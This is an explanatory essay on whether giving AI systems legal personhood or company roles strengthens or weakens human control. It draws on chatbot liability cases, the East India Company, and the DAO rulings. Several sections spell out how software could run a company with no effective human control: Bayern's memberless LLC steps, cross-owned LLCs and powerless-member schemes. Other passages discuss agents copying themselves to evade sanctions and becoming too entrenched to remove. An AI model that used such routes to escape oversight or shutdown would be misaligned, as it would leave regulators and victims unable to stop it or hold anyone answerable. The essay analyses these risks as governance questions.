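# Does Placing AI in Legal and Social Institutions Strengthen or Weaken Human Control?

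## Human control, legal persons and the two views

Institutional embedding means giving an AI system a recognised place in law, business or government. Sometimes that place comes with its own legal status, as it would for a company run by software. More often the system just fills a role, like the chatbot on a city's website that advises shopkeepers about local rules. Embedding matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act in the world, for example by buying, selling or signing contracts.

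*AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, dates the real growth of legal writing on AI personhood to the 1980s. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they cause, but the idea won little support. Lawmakers now disagree. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would create companies run by AI, while other legislatures have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

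Supporters of embedding AI in legal and social institutions expect this to make AI systems easier to govern. Opponents expect it to shield the systems and their owners, and to make the systems hard to remove.

### The parts of human control

Human control is people's ability to see what an AI system does, correct it, stop it, and hold someone answerable for it. People can have some of these abilities over a system and lack others, as they did with New York City's MyCity chatbot.

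The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with its regulations. The following spring, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it. The Markup recounts in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) that the chatbot's answers would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips or refusing cash. Anyone could find the errors by typing in a question, but correcting them was harder. Officials improved some answers, added a warning against treating the output as legal advice, and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would take. Almost two years later, the site still warned of inaccurate answers.

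New York City was always technically able to stop its chatbot. Mayor Eric Adams conceded within days that it was "wrong in some areas", but the city kept it online, as the Associated Press reported in *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The chatbot came down in February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. The city was legally responsible for the chatbot's mistakes, but nobody made it answer for them in court, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The city's power to stop the chatbot was a weak basis for control, because the city used it only once doing so became an easy way to save money.

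In more complicated systems, the parts of control may also lie with different people. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes an AI diagnostic tool in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time, but may have had little control over its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have greatly influenced the tool, but has no contact with patients. A patient who sues may need to prove why the tool produced a particular output, which requires expensive experts, and the developer may withhold the technical details as trade secrets. Even with those details, experts often cannot explain the output of a modern AI system. The Commission also warns of automation complacency, in which an operator starts to assume that a system is infallible as it improves, and watches it less closely.

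### Persons in law

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle. The Law Commission's list of its contents, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025), includes the ability to own property, enter contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm are together called private-law rights.

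Not every legal person holds the whole bundle of rights and duties. Novelli and colleagues point out that children are persons but normally need a guardian to make contracts or go to court for them. A company can make contracts and sue through its administrators, but it cannot marry. A legislature could therefore give AI agents a small bundle and withhold the rest. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, drawing on two precedents. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach, so the ship's status serves the people it harms. New Zealand's grant of personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017 instead gives people duties of care towards the river. The law could allow claims against an AI agent, as it does against a ship, without giving people duties of care towards the agent.

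Lawyers also distinguish natural persons from juristic persons. A natural person, today always a human, is a being whose personhood the law recognises but does not create. A juristic person is an entity, such as a company, whose personhood the law creates and can end. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that the distinction matters because a court can dissolve a company, or look past it to the people behind it, while a state has almost no lawful way to withdraw a human being's right to life, due process or freedom from slavery. Presumably, a court could likewise wind up an AI company that caused harm, whereas an AI system with the standing of a natural person would have a claim to go on existing.

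Alexander and colleagues add that juristic personhood is not a step toward natural personhood, because the two rest on separate bodies of law. Leibo and colleagues consider the distinction outdated, because they think communities confer every form of personhood, including that of humans, for practical reasons. They may be right philosophically, but judges still have to apply existing law, which protects a human being far more strongly than a company.

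### Limited liability

Most companies have limited liability, which means their owners normally lose only what they put in, whatever harm the company does. Suppose Maria puts €20,000 into a delivery company, and one of its vans injures a cyclist who wins €150,000 in court. The company pays its €20,000 and goes bankrupt, while Maria keeps her house and savings. Unless the company had insurance, the cyclist never receives the other €130,000. A victim's protection therefore depends on the company's capitalisation, meaning the assets it holds and can use to pay those it harms.

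The rule encourages people to invest in new businesses, and it has exceptions. Where owners use a company to commit fraud or injustice, a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay, as Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?*

AI could upset this balance. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks who would pay for harm. New AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among many of them. If an owner puts €1 million and a hundred AI agents in one company, anyone harmed by one of the agents can claim against the full million. If each agent is instead in its own entity with €10,000, the same victim can claim against only €10,000. Requiring each entity to hold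 a minimum sum does not help much, because the owner can divide the business more finely.

Zucca also worries that many of these entities would run on the same underlying model. One defect could then cause harm through all of them at once, which would defeat the usual method of spreading risk across a pool. Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control and making developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models. The analysis is theoretical, but it identifies a weakness in any scheme that sets capital requirements separately for each entity.

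### Who answers for AI today

AI systems are currently property or products. Alexander and colleagues found that lawmakers and courts class them as objects wherever they have decided the question. When an object causes harm, courts look for an owner, manufacturer or user to hold responsible, as they do when a dog bites someone. The same approach works for contracts. Software has long made contracts on people's behalf, and Chesterman compares this to writing with a pen, where a slip binds the author. Statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make these contracts valid without making the software a legal person.

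One company, Air Canada, did try to disclaim responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

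Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

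This was a small case, and the phrase about a separate entity is the tribunal's own wording for an argument that the airline barely made. Others have since reached the same result more carefully. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, published its final statement on liability for AI harms in English private law. Its premise, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so someone else must be responsible. Legal IT Insider reports in *AI liability clarified?* that businesses cannot escape responsibility for false information on the ground that a chatbot produced it. However, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms that they could not foresee.

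The European Union is making it easier to hold producers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive brings software and AI systems under strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the producer was careless. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

Judges are unlikely to make AI systems legal persons on their own initiative, so any change will probably have to come from legislatures. Novelli and colleagues cite a study of American cases on artificial entities in which the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45%).

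### How embedding might constrain an AI system

The argument for changing the law starts with cases where there is nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. An owner might also hide behind anonymous shell companies. They argue that requiring every AI agent to have a responsible human sponsor does not solve the problem, because sponsors die or disappear.

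Embedding could help by giving such an agent a registered identity against which people can bring claims, as they can against a ship. Registration would also create a record of who operates the agent and what code it runs, which a registrar could check. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents and keep logs of registered ones. Finally, a court cannot fine an agent that owns nothing. Embedding could let the agent hold property, and the threat of losing it may deter harmful behaviour, as it does with companies.

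These mechanisms work only if identities are hard to replace. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, like a business owner who abandons an indebted company and opens another under a new name. Deterrence also works only if the prospect of a loss changes what the agent does. That is a fair assumption for a company, because the people who run it want to keep their money, but it needs evidence for an AI agent.

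### How embedding might entrench it

Opponents fear entrenchment, where removing or changing a system has become legally, economically or politically difficult. Assets can lead to entrenchment because the bank balance that a court could seize also pays for servers and could pay for lawyers.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that legal personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be disastrous, partly because humans could lose control of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari have expressed a related fear that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would still allow an off-switch, meaning a reversible suspension, even if it made permanent deletion harder.

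An AI system can also become entrenched without legal status if people come to depend on it. Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent that directs payments or runs an important supply chain may become like a bank that is "too big to fail". They conclude that personhood might help a government manage the risk by giving it a definite entity to deal with. An opponent of personhood could instead argue that an agent that is already hard to switch off should not have rights as well.

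Critics object to AI legal persons with few assets as well as to wealthy ones. If a self-driving car were a legal person, Chesterman observes, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for an accident, even if the car owned nothing and could not pay. An AI person with few assets protects its owner at the victim's expense, while one with many assets can pay its victims but is harder to remove. Raising the capital requirement eases the first problem but may worsen the second.

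The mechanisms need not come as a package, however. A register can supply a record and an address without giving an AI agent any property at all. It makes little sense, then, to argue about embedding in general. Much depends on the particular arrangement, and five questions help in judging one:

- Who can stop the system, and do they have a reason to?
- Who pays when it causes harm, and from what assets?
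- Who can see what it does?
- What does it stand to lose?
- What would removing it cost, and who would bear that cost?

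## The East India Company: a legal person that gained power

Both sides of the argument over AI companies cite the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century. *A Company That Was Nobody*, an essay in favour of companies run by AI agents, credits the Dutch East India Company with introducing limited liability. According to Metodo Viral's *Artificial intelligence and legal personality*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, draws on the same company and has compared Buenos Aires with Amsterdam. The historian Yuval Harari takes the opposite lesson. In a column that appears in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, he recalls that the company became a "company state" that ruled conquered people in Indonesia for its shareholders' profit.

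On 31 December 1600, Queen Elizabeth I made the English East India Company a body that could buy land, sue and be sued, and outlive its members (*The Constitution of the First English East India Company*). *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) traces modern corporate personhood to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, but the English company had many of the same rights slightly earlier. The Dutch company was far larger, with a capital of about £540,000 against the £68,373 that the English raised for their first voyage. The English company lasted longer, though, and the many statutes that Parliament passed to control it make it the better test of human control over a legal person.

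### A charter the Crown could end

At the start, the state held nearly all the power. The Privy Council, which advised the Queen, refused the merchants' first request in 1599 because granting it might have upset peace talks with Spain, and the merchants postponed their voyage. The charter they obtained the next year gave them a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. The Crown could end the charter on two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm. James I made the charter perpetual in 1609, but kept a right to end it on three years' notice if it harmed the nation.

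Later kings gave the company powers that no ordinary business has. Charles II let it make war on non-Christian peoples, judge the inhabitants of its settlements and mint coins. In 1669 he handed it Bombay for £10 a year. These grants probably suited the Crown, which could not easily protect trade so far away. By 1689 the company had resolved that revenue must "make us a nation in India".

The first serious attempt to remove the company came in the early 1690s, when the House of Commons asked William III to dissolve it on three years' notice. William promised only to consider the request. The company was also fighting a proposal to limit its joint capital to 21 years. It compared the limit to making someone plant an orchard and then move the trees. It had already spent up to £300,000 on a fortified settlement in Sumatra.

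In 1693, the company missed a payment on a new tax, which made its charters legally void. William could have let the company end by doing nothing, but he gave it a new charter that October, saying that enforcing the forfeiture would cause disorder, especially in "the Remote Parts of the World". Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company, had also paid large bribes to secure the new charter.

The lapse did give William some leverage. He restored the charter on condition that the company accept new rules, which soon included the 21-year limit and public access to its share-transfer books. In January 1694 the Commons went further, resolving that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless Parliament forbade it. The company told its agents in Asia to ignore the resolution, and the Commons could do little about it from that distance.

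Loans then tied the government to the company. In 1698 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Montagu, needed £2 million and offered the Indian trade to a new company whose members would lend the money. The old company subscribed £315,000 of the loan, which gave it a large stake in its rival, and by 1709 the two had merged. During the merger Parliament extended the monopoly in return for another £1.2 million. In 1711 it agreed that repaying the original £2 million would not end the company's privileges. Parliament later granted further extensions in return for loans, including one of more than £1 million in 1744.

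### Bengal and the rescue of 1772

The company's victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 made it the strongest power in north-eastern India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the company, estimated the gross revenue at £4 million a year and the net income at £1.65 million. Shareholders pushed the dividend up from 6% to 12.5% within two years.

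Politicians in London asked whether a trading company could lawfully acquire territory for itself. Parliament could have claimed Bengal for the Crown, but in 1767 it let the company keep its territories for the time being in return for £400,000 a year to the Treasury, and capped the company's dividend at 10%. After that, any measure that reduced the company's income also put the Treasury's annual payment at risk.

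When ministers made the bargain, they mistakenly assumed that the company was making enormous profits. In fact, its debts had passed £6 million. It was supporting an army of about 30,000 men and paying roughly £1 million a year to the emperor, to the local ruler of Bengal and to others. Its employees, however, were getting rich. A Commons committee later found that Indian princes and others in Bengal had given nearly £6 million in presents between 1757 and 1766. Some employees came home and spent their fortunes on country estates and parliamentary boroughs, which gave them influence over Parliament, the body that was supposed to regulate the company.

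Famine struck Bengal in 1770. History Home's *British India* estimates that it killed one sixth of the population, while other histories estimate more than a third. According to History Home, the company's territorial revenue fell by £400,000 while its military costs rose by over £160,000. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12% and more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of the payments due over the next three months, and in August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the company.

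North could have let the company fail, but the Treasury would have lost the £400,000 a year the company paid it, and somebody else would have had to pay the army in Bengal. The company had become too important to close, and some writers fear that an AI agent might become so too.

The crisis gave Parliament more control over the company's finances than a century of charters had. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million at 4% and suspended the company's annual payment to the government. In return, Parliament capped the dividend at 6% until the loan was repaid and required accounts every six months. The company repaid the loan within about five years.

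### From the Regulating Act to dissolution

Parliament also used the crisis to change how the company governed India. It admitted in the opening of the Regulating Act of 1773 that the powers in the company's charters had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses. The act appointed a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors to run Bengal, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta to hear complaints against the company's employees.

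The Act was vague about whether the court or the council had final authority. When a sheriff's men tried to enforce one of the court's writs against an Indian landholder, company soldiers drove them off on the council's orders, and the authorities in England did not object. An amending Act of 1781 mostly favoured the council. The Commons then resolved that Hastings should be recalled. The company's directors were willing, but its shareholders outvoted them and kept him in office.

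Charles James Fox, a minister in the coalition government of 1783, proposed to replace the company's directors and shareholders' meeting with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The plan failed mainly because Fox's allies would have controlled every appointment in India. It passed the Commons easily, but George III had the House of Lords defeat it and then dismissed the government. Nineteen years after the company was granted Bengal's taxes, William Pitt's India Act of 1784 placed it under a Board of Control, whose six commissioners answered to the government. The act left appointments with the company.

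From 1793 Parliament renewed the company's charter every twenty years, and it used the renewals to dismantle the company's business. In 1813 it opened the Indian trade to competitors but left the company its monopoly in China. In 1833 it ended the company's trading, and in 1853 it removed the directors' power to choose civil servants. Yet *The East India Company 1784-1834* (1940) describes how the company became the paramount power in India while losing its trading privileges. The company was changing from a business that governed into a department of the British state with private shareholders.

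Parliament ended the company's rule in 1858, after the rebellion of the previous year, and transferred its territories and the apparatus for ruling them to the Crown. The company itself survived until 1874, when the government bought out the shareholders' dividends and dissolved it. The people of India, who had no say in any of these Acts, were still ruled through the system the company had built.

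### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Supporters of AI companies can fairly claim that legal status gave Parliament ways to control the East India Company. Parliament could cap the company's dividends, inspect its accounts, and change the terms of its charter at each expiry date. It could also dissolve the company, a power that some defenders of AI rights cite in answer to fears about switching off an AI system. But this power was of little use when exercising it was expensive. In 1693 and 1772, the state could have let the company end without passing a law to abolish it, but both times it saved the company.

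To become a ruler, the company needed more than the rights to own property and sue that its first charter gave it. It also needed a monopoly and an army, which the Crown allowed it, and the right to collect taxes, which the emperor granted. An AI company formed under ordinary company law would have none of these, so the precedent is less alarming than Harari suggests. But the company gained much of its hold over British governments by lending them money, which any rich company can do. Companies run by AI could also donate to political campaigns, as Harari warns in a column summarised in AI Directory's *FT column warns against AI agents legal personhood*. If the East India Company is a guide, a legislature that creates such companies should set an expiry date on their legal status and avoid depending on their money.

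Unlike earlier companies, AI companies would have no people in charge. Existing corporations "still have humans on their boards", Harari notes in a statement quoted in HitRecord's *Should AI have legal personhood*, and the threat of jail that deters humans does not work on software. But jail was never much of a threat to the East India Company's leaders. A 1754 law allowed English courts to punish its governors and councils for oppression, but the Commons rejected a motion condemning Clive in 1773, and Hastings was acquitted in 1795 after a seven-year trial. Parliament had more success controlling the company through money and appointments.

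Those methods depended on people too. The dividend cap worked because shareholders wanted their dividends, and an AI company might have no shareholders. Brakel also doubts that a fine would deter an AI system. Brakel's claim that every corporate decision can be traced to an identifiable human director is less convincing. The council in Bengal decided by majority vote, thousands of miles from the directors, and many of the worst abuses were employees' private dealings.

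A post on the Oxford law faculty's blog (University of Oxford, 2021) argues that handing control to AI would be less radical than it appears, because companies have long been separate from their human owners. It traces this separation to 1657, when the East India Company's board took on a duty to serve the company's permanent capital instead of following shareholders' instructions. But the separation was far from complete, since shareholders were still able to keep Hastings in office. The board was also still made up of people, whom the government could bargain with or replace.

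The remaining differences Brakel identifies are speed and copying. The old companies could act only as fast as their officers, whereas an AI system can start thousands of copies of itself. Even so, the East India Company's officers in Bengal could start a war before the directors in London heard of it, because letters took months. A regulator with access to an AI company's records might be much better informed than Lord North was, but would probably have less time. Parliament needed nineteen years and several failed attempts to bring the government of Bengal under a minister's control. If an AI company grew as quickly as Brakel fears, there would not be time for so many mistakes.

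## Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American statutes already allow an AI system to run a company of its own. If he is right, bills like Delaware's would be partly unnecessary.

The argument depends on the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost as they like. They do this in an operating agreement, a private contract that they normally don't have to file with the state. Corporations face stricter rules. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, their managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm can be managed by a legal person, such as another company.

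### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the method as follows:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
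4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the agreement makes the software's decisions the company's. If the software decides to rent a server, the company owes the rent. Businesses already do this on a small scale. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) gives the example of owners whose pay depends on a formula that only a computer works out. The result binds them even if nobody understands the calculation.

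The software would not have to be very intelligent. A program that brokers cloud storage would be enough, provided the company could respond to lawsuits. A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant that fails to appear, so Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

The legal dispute is mostly about what happens when the founder leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under that text, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. New York's statute explicitly allows a different period, giving a company without members 180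 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes Bayern's observation that the period could be a million years.

### Scherer's reading of the same statutes

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects this interpretation, and Bayern's reply summarises Scherer's main arguments. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also argues that the uniform act is written for companies run by members or managers, which leaves no room for software. Finally, Scherer thinks that legislators plainly meant people to have ultimate control, and that courts would reject a reading of the statutes that led to such an absurd result.

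Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for companies with no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so the term does not imply that the company must have a member. Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Lawyers use provisions like these to set up "shelf" companies, which stay unused until someone needs them.

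Bayern's argument about the wording is stronger. But a shelf company exists for the people who will eventually join it, and a legislature that let a company go without owners temporarily may not have meant to allow it permanently. At least one federal judge has read a similar statute narrowly. *The Memberless LLC And Diversity* reports that in *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), Judge Richard Boulware found that California's LLC act has no procedure for creating a company without members. However, that case was about federal jurisdiction, and Bayern's company has a member when it is created. No court appears to have ruled on a company whose last member left to put software in charge.

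Bayern also doubts that judges could easily undo such a company. Suppose one buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. They have no obvious legal claim. If the seller sued, a court would hardly return the house and let the seller keep the money too. The example is persuasive for a company that has harmed nobody. A court would probably be less patient with one that had defrauded its customers, who would have a legal claim.

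Dissolving the company would not stop it immediately either. A dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years, and it can still bring lawsuits during that time. Bayern thinks an algorithm could even control the winding-up.

### Members without power

Even if Scherer is right, a founder could get around the requirement to have members. In one of Bayern's variants, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so each company still has a member but no human is a member of either. Corporate law stops companies from using this kind of cross-ownership to vote their own shares, but LLC statutes generally do not.

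Another variant keeps human members but takes away their power. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and writes an agreement under which 990 of them must approve any decision. Twenty of the strangers also promise, for a little more money, to always vote no. At most 980 can vote yes, so the members can never overrule the software. A few friends who support the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. Bayern notes that Scherer appears to accept that arrangements like these could work in practice.

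The number of human members is a poor measure of human control over a company. The only human member of an ordinary LLC can rewrite the operating agreement and take back control from the software, but 1,000 powerless members cannot. A law that only required every LLC to have a human member would therefore achieve little. It would need to require a person with the power to overrule the software, and forbid agreements that remove that power.

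The state would keep some control over a company without human members. Bayern accepts that governments could still regulate, sue or dissolve it, and that legislatures could change the statutes to prevent new ones. But someone would first have to find out that software was in charge, which could be hard because operating agreements are private.

### One permissive state

Even if a state's legislature closed the gap, companies formed in other states might still use it there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it governs itself. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), for example, an investor in a Delaware corporation wanted a separate vote on a merger. California law would have granted the vote because of the company's ties to California, but Delaware's Supreme Court applied Delaware law and denied it.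 A company without members could likewise form in one permissive state and do business in the others.

The doctrine covers who may vote or act for a company, but not whether the company has broken a contract or injured somebody. A state can also require a company to hold a licence to sell insurance there, whoever runs it. So one permissive state could recognise a company run by software, but other states could still regulate what it does.

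LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, considers these powers inadequate. States compete to attract company registrations, and a company that dislikes a new restriction can easily move its registration elsewhere. Governments, particularly in the United States, also cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot identify the ones that software controls. LoPucki concludes that these conditions make it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control. LoPucki lists the political spending that worries Harari among such a company's powers, and Powell repeats the list.

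There is some evidence of this competition. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through code. Vermont, for example, lets an LLC conduct all of its governance through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that no single party can easily alter it. These laws may not matter much, though, because an ordinary LLC is already so flexible.

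"Virtually impossible" is too strong, because Congress can set a rule for every state. It did so in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report who owns or controls them. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, counts such rules as a partial answer to LoPucki. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

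Daniel Gervais and John Nay also expect companies run by AI, but propose making the AI systems law-abiding. In *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023), a newspaper version of their 2023 argument in the journal *Science*, they suggest training AI systems on legal materials and feedback from lawyers. Separate AI systems would check an organisation's compliance. Courts could still order an AI-run company to pay damages or stop what it was doing. Gervais and Nay add that the company's business partners would expect it to carry liability insurance, which would give the AI system a reason to learn and obey the law.

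That reason depends on the AI system trying to keep the company in business, which a misaligned system might not do. The insurance would still be valuable, because an insurer could pay victims regardless of the AI system's goals and could refuse to cover a company it did not trust. But business partners insist on insurance mainly to protect themselves. A cyclist hit by the company's van cannot ask for it in advance, so the law would have to make it compulsory.

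### What courts did with DAOs

Courts have more experience with decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which are groups that pool money and make decisions by voting with digital tokens. Code on a blockchain carries out at least some of those decisions. Many DAOs never registered as companies, and some of their founders hoped this would leave regulators with nobody to pursue.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a cryptocurrency trading platform through an ordinary company, bZeroX. In August 2021 they handed control of the platform to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) complaint, one of them had said beforehand that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to, because they would have given everything to the community. The plan was much like a founder leaving an LLC.

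The plan did not protect the founders, Bean and Kistner. In September 2022 the CFTC, which regulates American derivatives markets, announced a $250,000 settlement with them and their company over illegal trading services and sued the DAO the same day. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the papers through a help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick, in the federal court in San Francisco, also had the agency serve Bean and Kistner as token holders. He then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that can be sued under its own name in California.

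Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. He held that the DAO was a "person" under federal commodities law, fined it $643,542, and banned it from trading. He also ordered the DAO and its web hosts to take down its website. It is unclear whether the CFTC collected the fine. An order against a website can work without the DAO's cooperation because web hosts are easy to find, but they cannot remove code from a blockchain.

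Christian Sarcuni and other users of the same platform sued the people behind it for negligence after a hacker deceived one of its developers with a phishing message in November 2021 and stole about $55 million. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns, in San Diego, allowed *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* to go ahead against alleged token holders. Under California law, people who carry on a business together as co-owners for profit form a general partnership, even if they never intended to. Burns found it plausible that the token holders had formed one, since they could vote on how to run the business and how to distribute its money.

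This was much worse for the token holders than owning a company, because each partner in a general partnership is personally liable for all its debts. If Maria's delivery business had been a partnership, the injured cyclist could have claimed her house and savings. But Burns was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he decided only that the users had a case to argue, not that anyone owed them money.

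Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar approach in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Lido pools cryptocurrency and earns rewards on it for its users. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens, lost money, and claimed that Lido should have registered them as securities. In November 2024 Chhabria ruled that Lido could be a general partnership, and that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be liable as partners because Samuels alleged that they had helped to run it. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because its alleged involvement was too slight. Chhabria also rejected the argument that Lido was not an entity that could be sued, because as Samuels described it, Lido was a business run by people rather than autonomous software. This ruling too was preliminary and awarded no damages.

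These judges looked past the software to the people using it, much as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. That approach would be much less effective against Bayern's company, because it has no members to treat as partners and a founder who has registered an LLC has the protection that Ooki's founders lacked. The DAO cases are therefore a warning only to people who neglect the legal paperwork, which a good lawyer would handle.

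The approach would also work less well if AI agents became the voters. *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post about AI and company law, raises the possibility that "digital minds" could hold most of a DAO's votes and elect one of their own as its administrator. AI agents are not legal persons, so they presumably could not be partners. Any humans who still held tokens might then be liable for decisions on which the AI agents had outvoted them.

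### Code that nobody owns

A US federal appeals court has since dealt with software that nobody could control. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In 2020, a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers permanently removed anyone's ability to change some of its code. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the sanctions law covers only property, and that this unchangeable code was not property because nobody could own it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

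The case concerns only one statute, which Congress could amend. But the code kept running while the sanctions were in force. The Treasury could punish Americans for using it but could not shut it down. It would be harder to put an AI agent beyond a government's reach in this way, because the agent needs far more computing power than a blockchain provides, so somebody has to supply the servers.

State legislatures have offered DAOs a legal form, with varying safeguards. Wyoming's 2021 law let DAOs register as LLCs, but those managed by an algorithm could register only if someone could update their code. The law also dissolved any DAO that did nothing for a year. In 2024, Wyoming added a type of non-profit association for DAOs that requires at least 100 members and protects them from the association's debts. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that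 a clinic at the school has explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO.

Registering a DAO gives victims an entity to sue, so they don't have to serve papers through a chat box. It also removes the personal liability that made token holders worth suing. Unless the law requires the DAO to hold enough money or insurance, victims may identify the defendant more easily but recover less.

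### Brensing's company inside a company

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, proposes using company law while keeping humans involved. An AI system would direct an operating company, which could sign contracts, own assets and sell services. A holding company would own the operating company, act as its formal director and bear ultimate liability. A natural person would control the holding company and could veto the AI system's decisions or shut down its operations.

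The operating company would keep secure logs of its important decisions, publish quarterly reports and undergo an annual outside audit. Events such as a crime, a serious security breach or any work on weapons would immediately suspend the AI system's authority. Problems such as repeated complaints or a lasting shortage of revenue would lead to a review. During a suspension, the holding company would take over so that the operating company could continue under human direction.

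This arrangement offers much better human control than a company with no members, since a known person can stop the AI system and has records to consult. It is less clear that the person would want to stop it. Brensing intends "arbitrary" shutdowns to have reputational and legal consequences, which would discourage an owner from interfering for selfish reasons but could also make a cautious one hesitate when the evidence of danger was incomplete. The rules for spending profits could also weaken human control. Half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities, and the operating company would keep the other half, partly to expand its capabilities. As profits grew, more money would go toward strengthening the position of AI systems like the one running the company.

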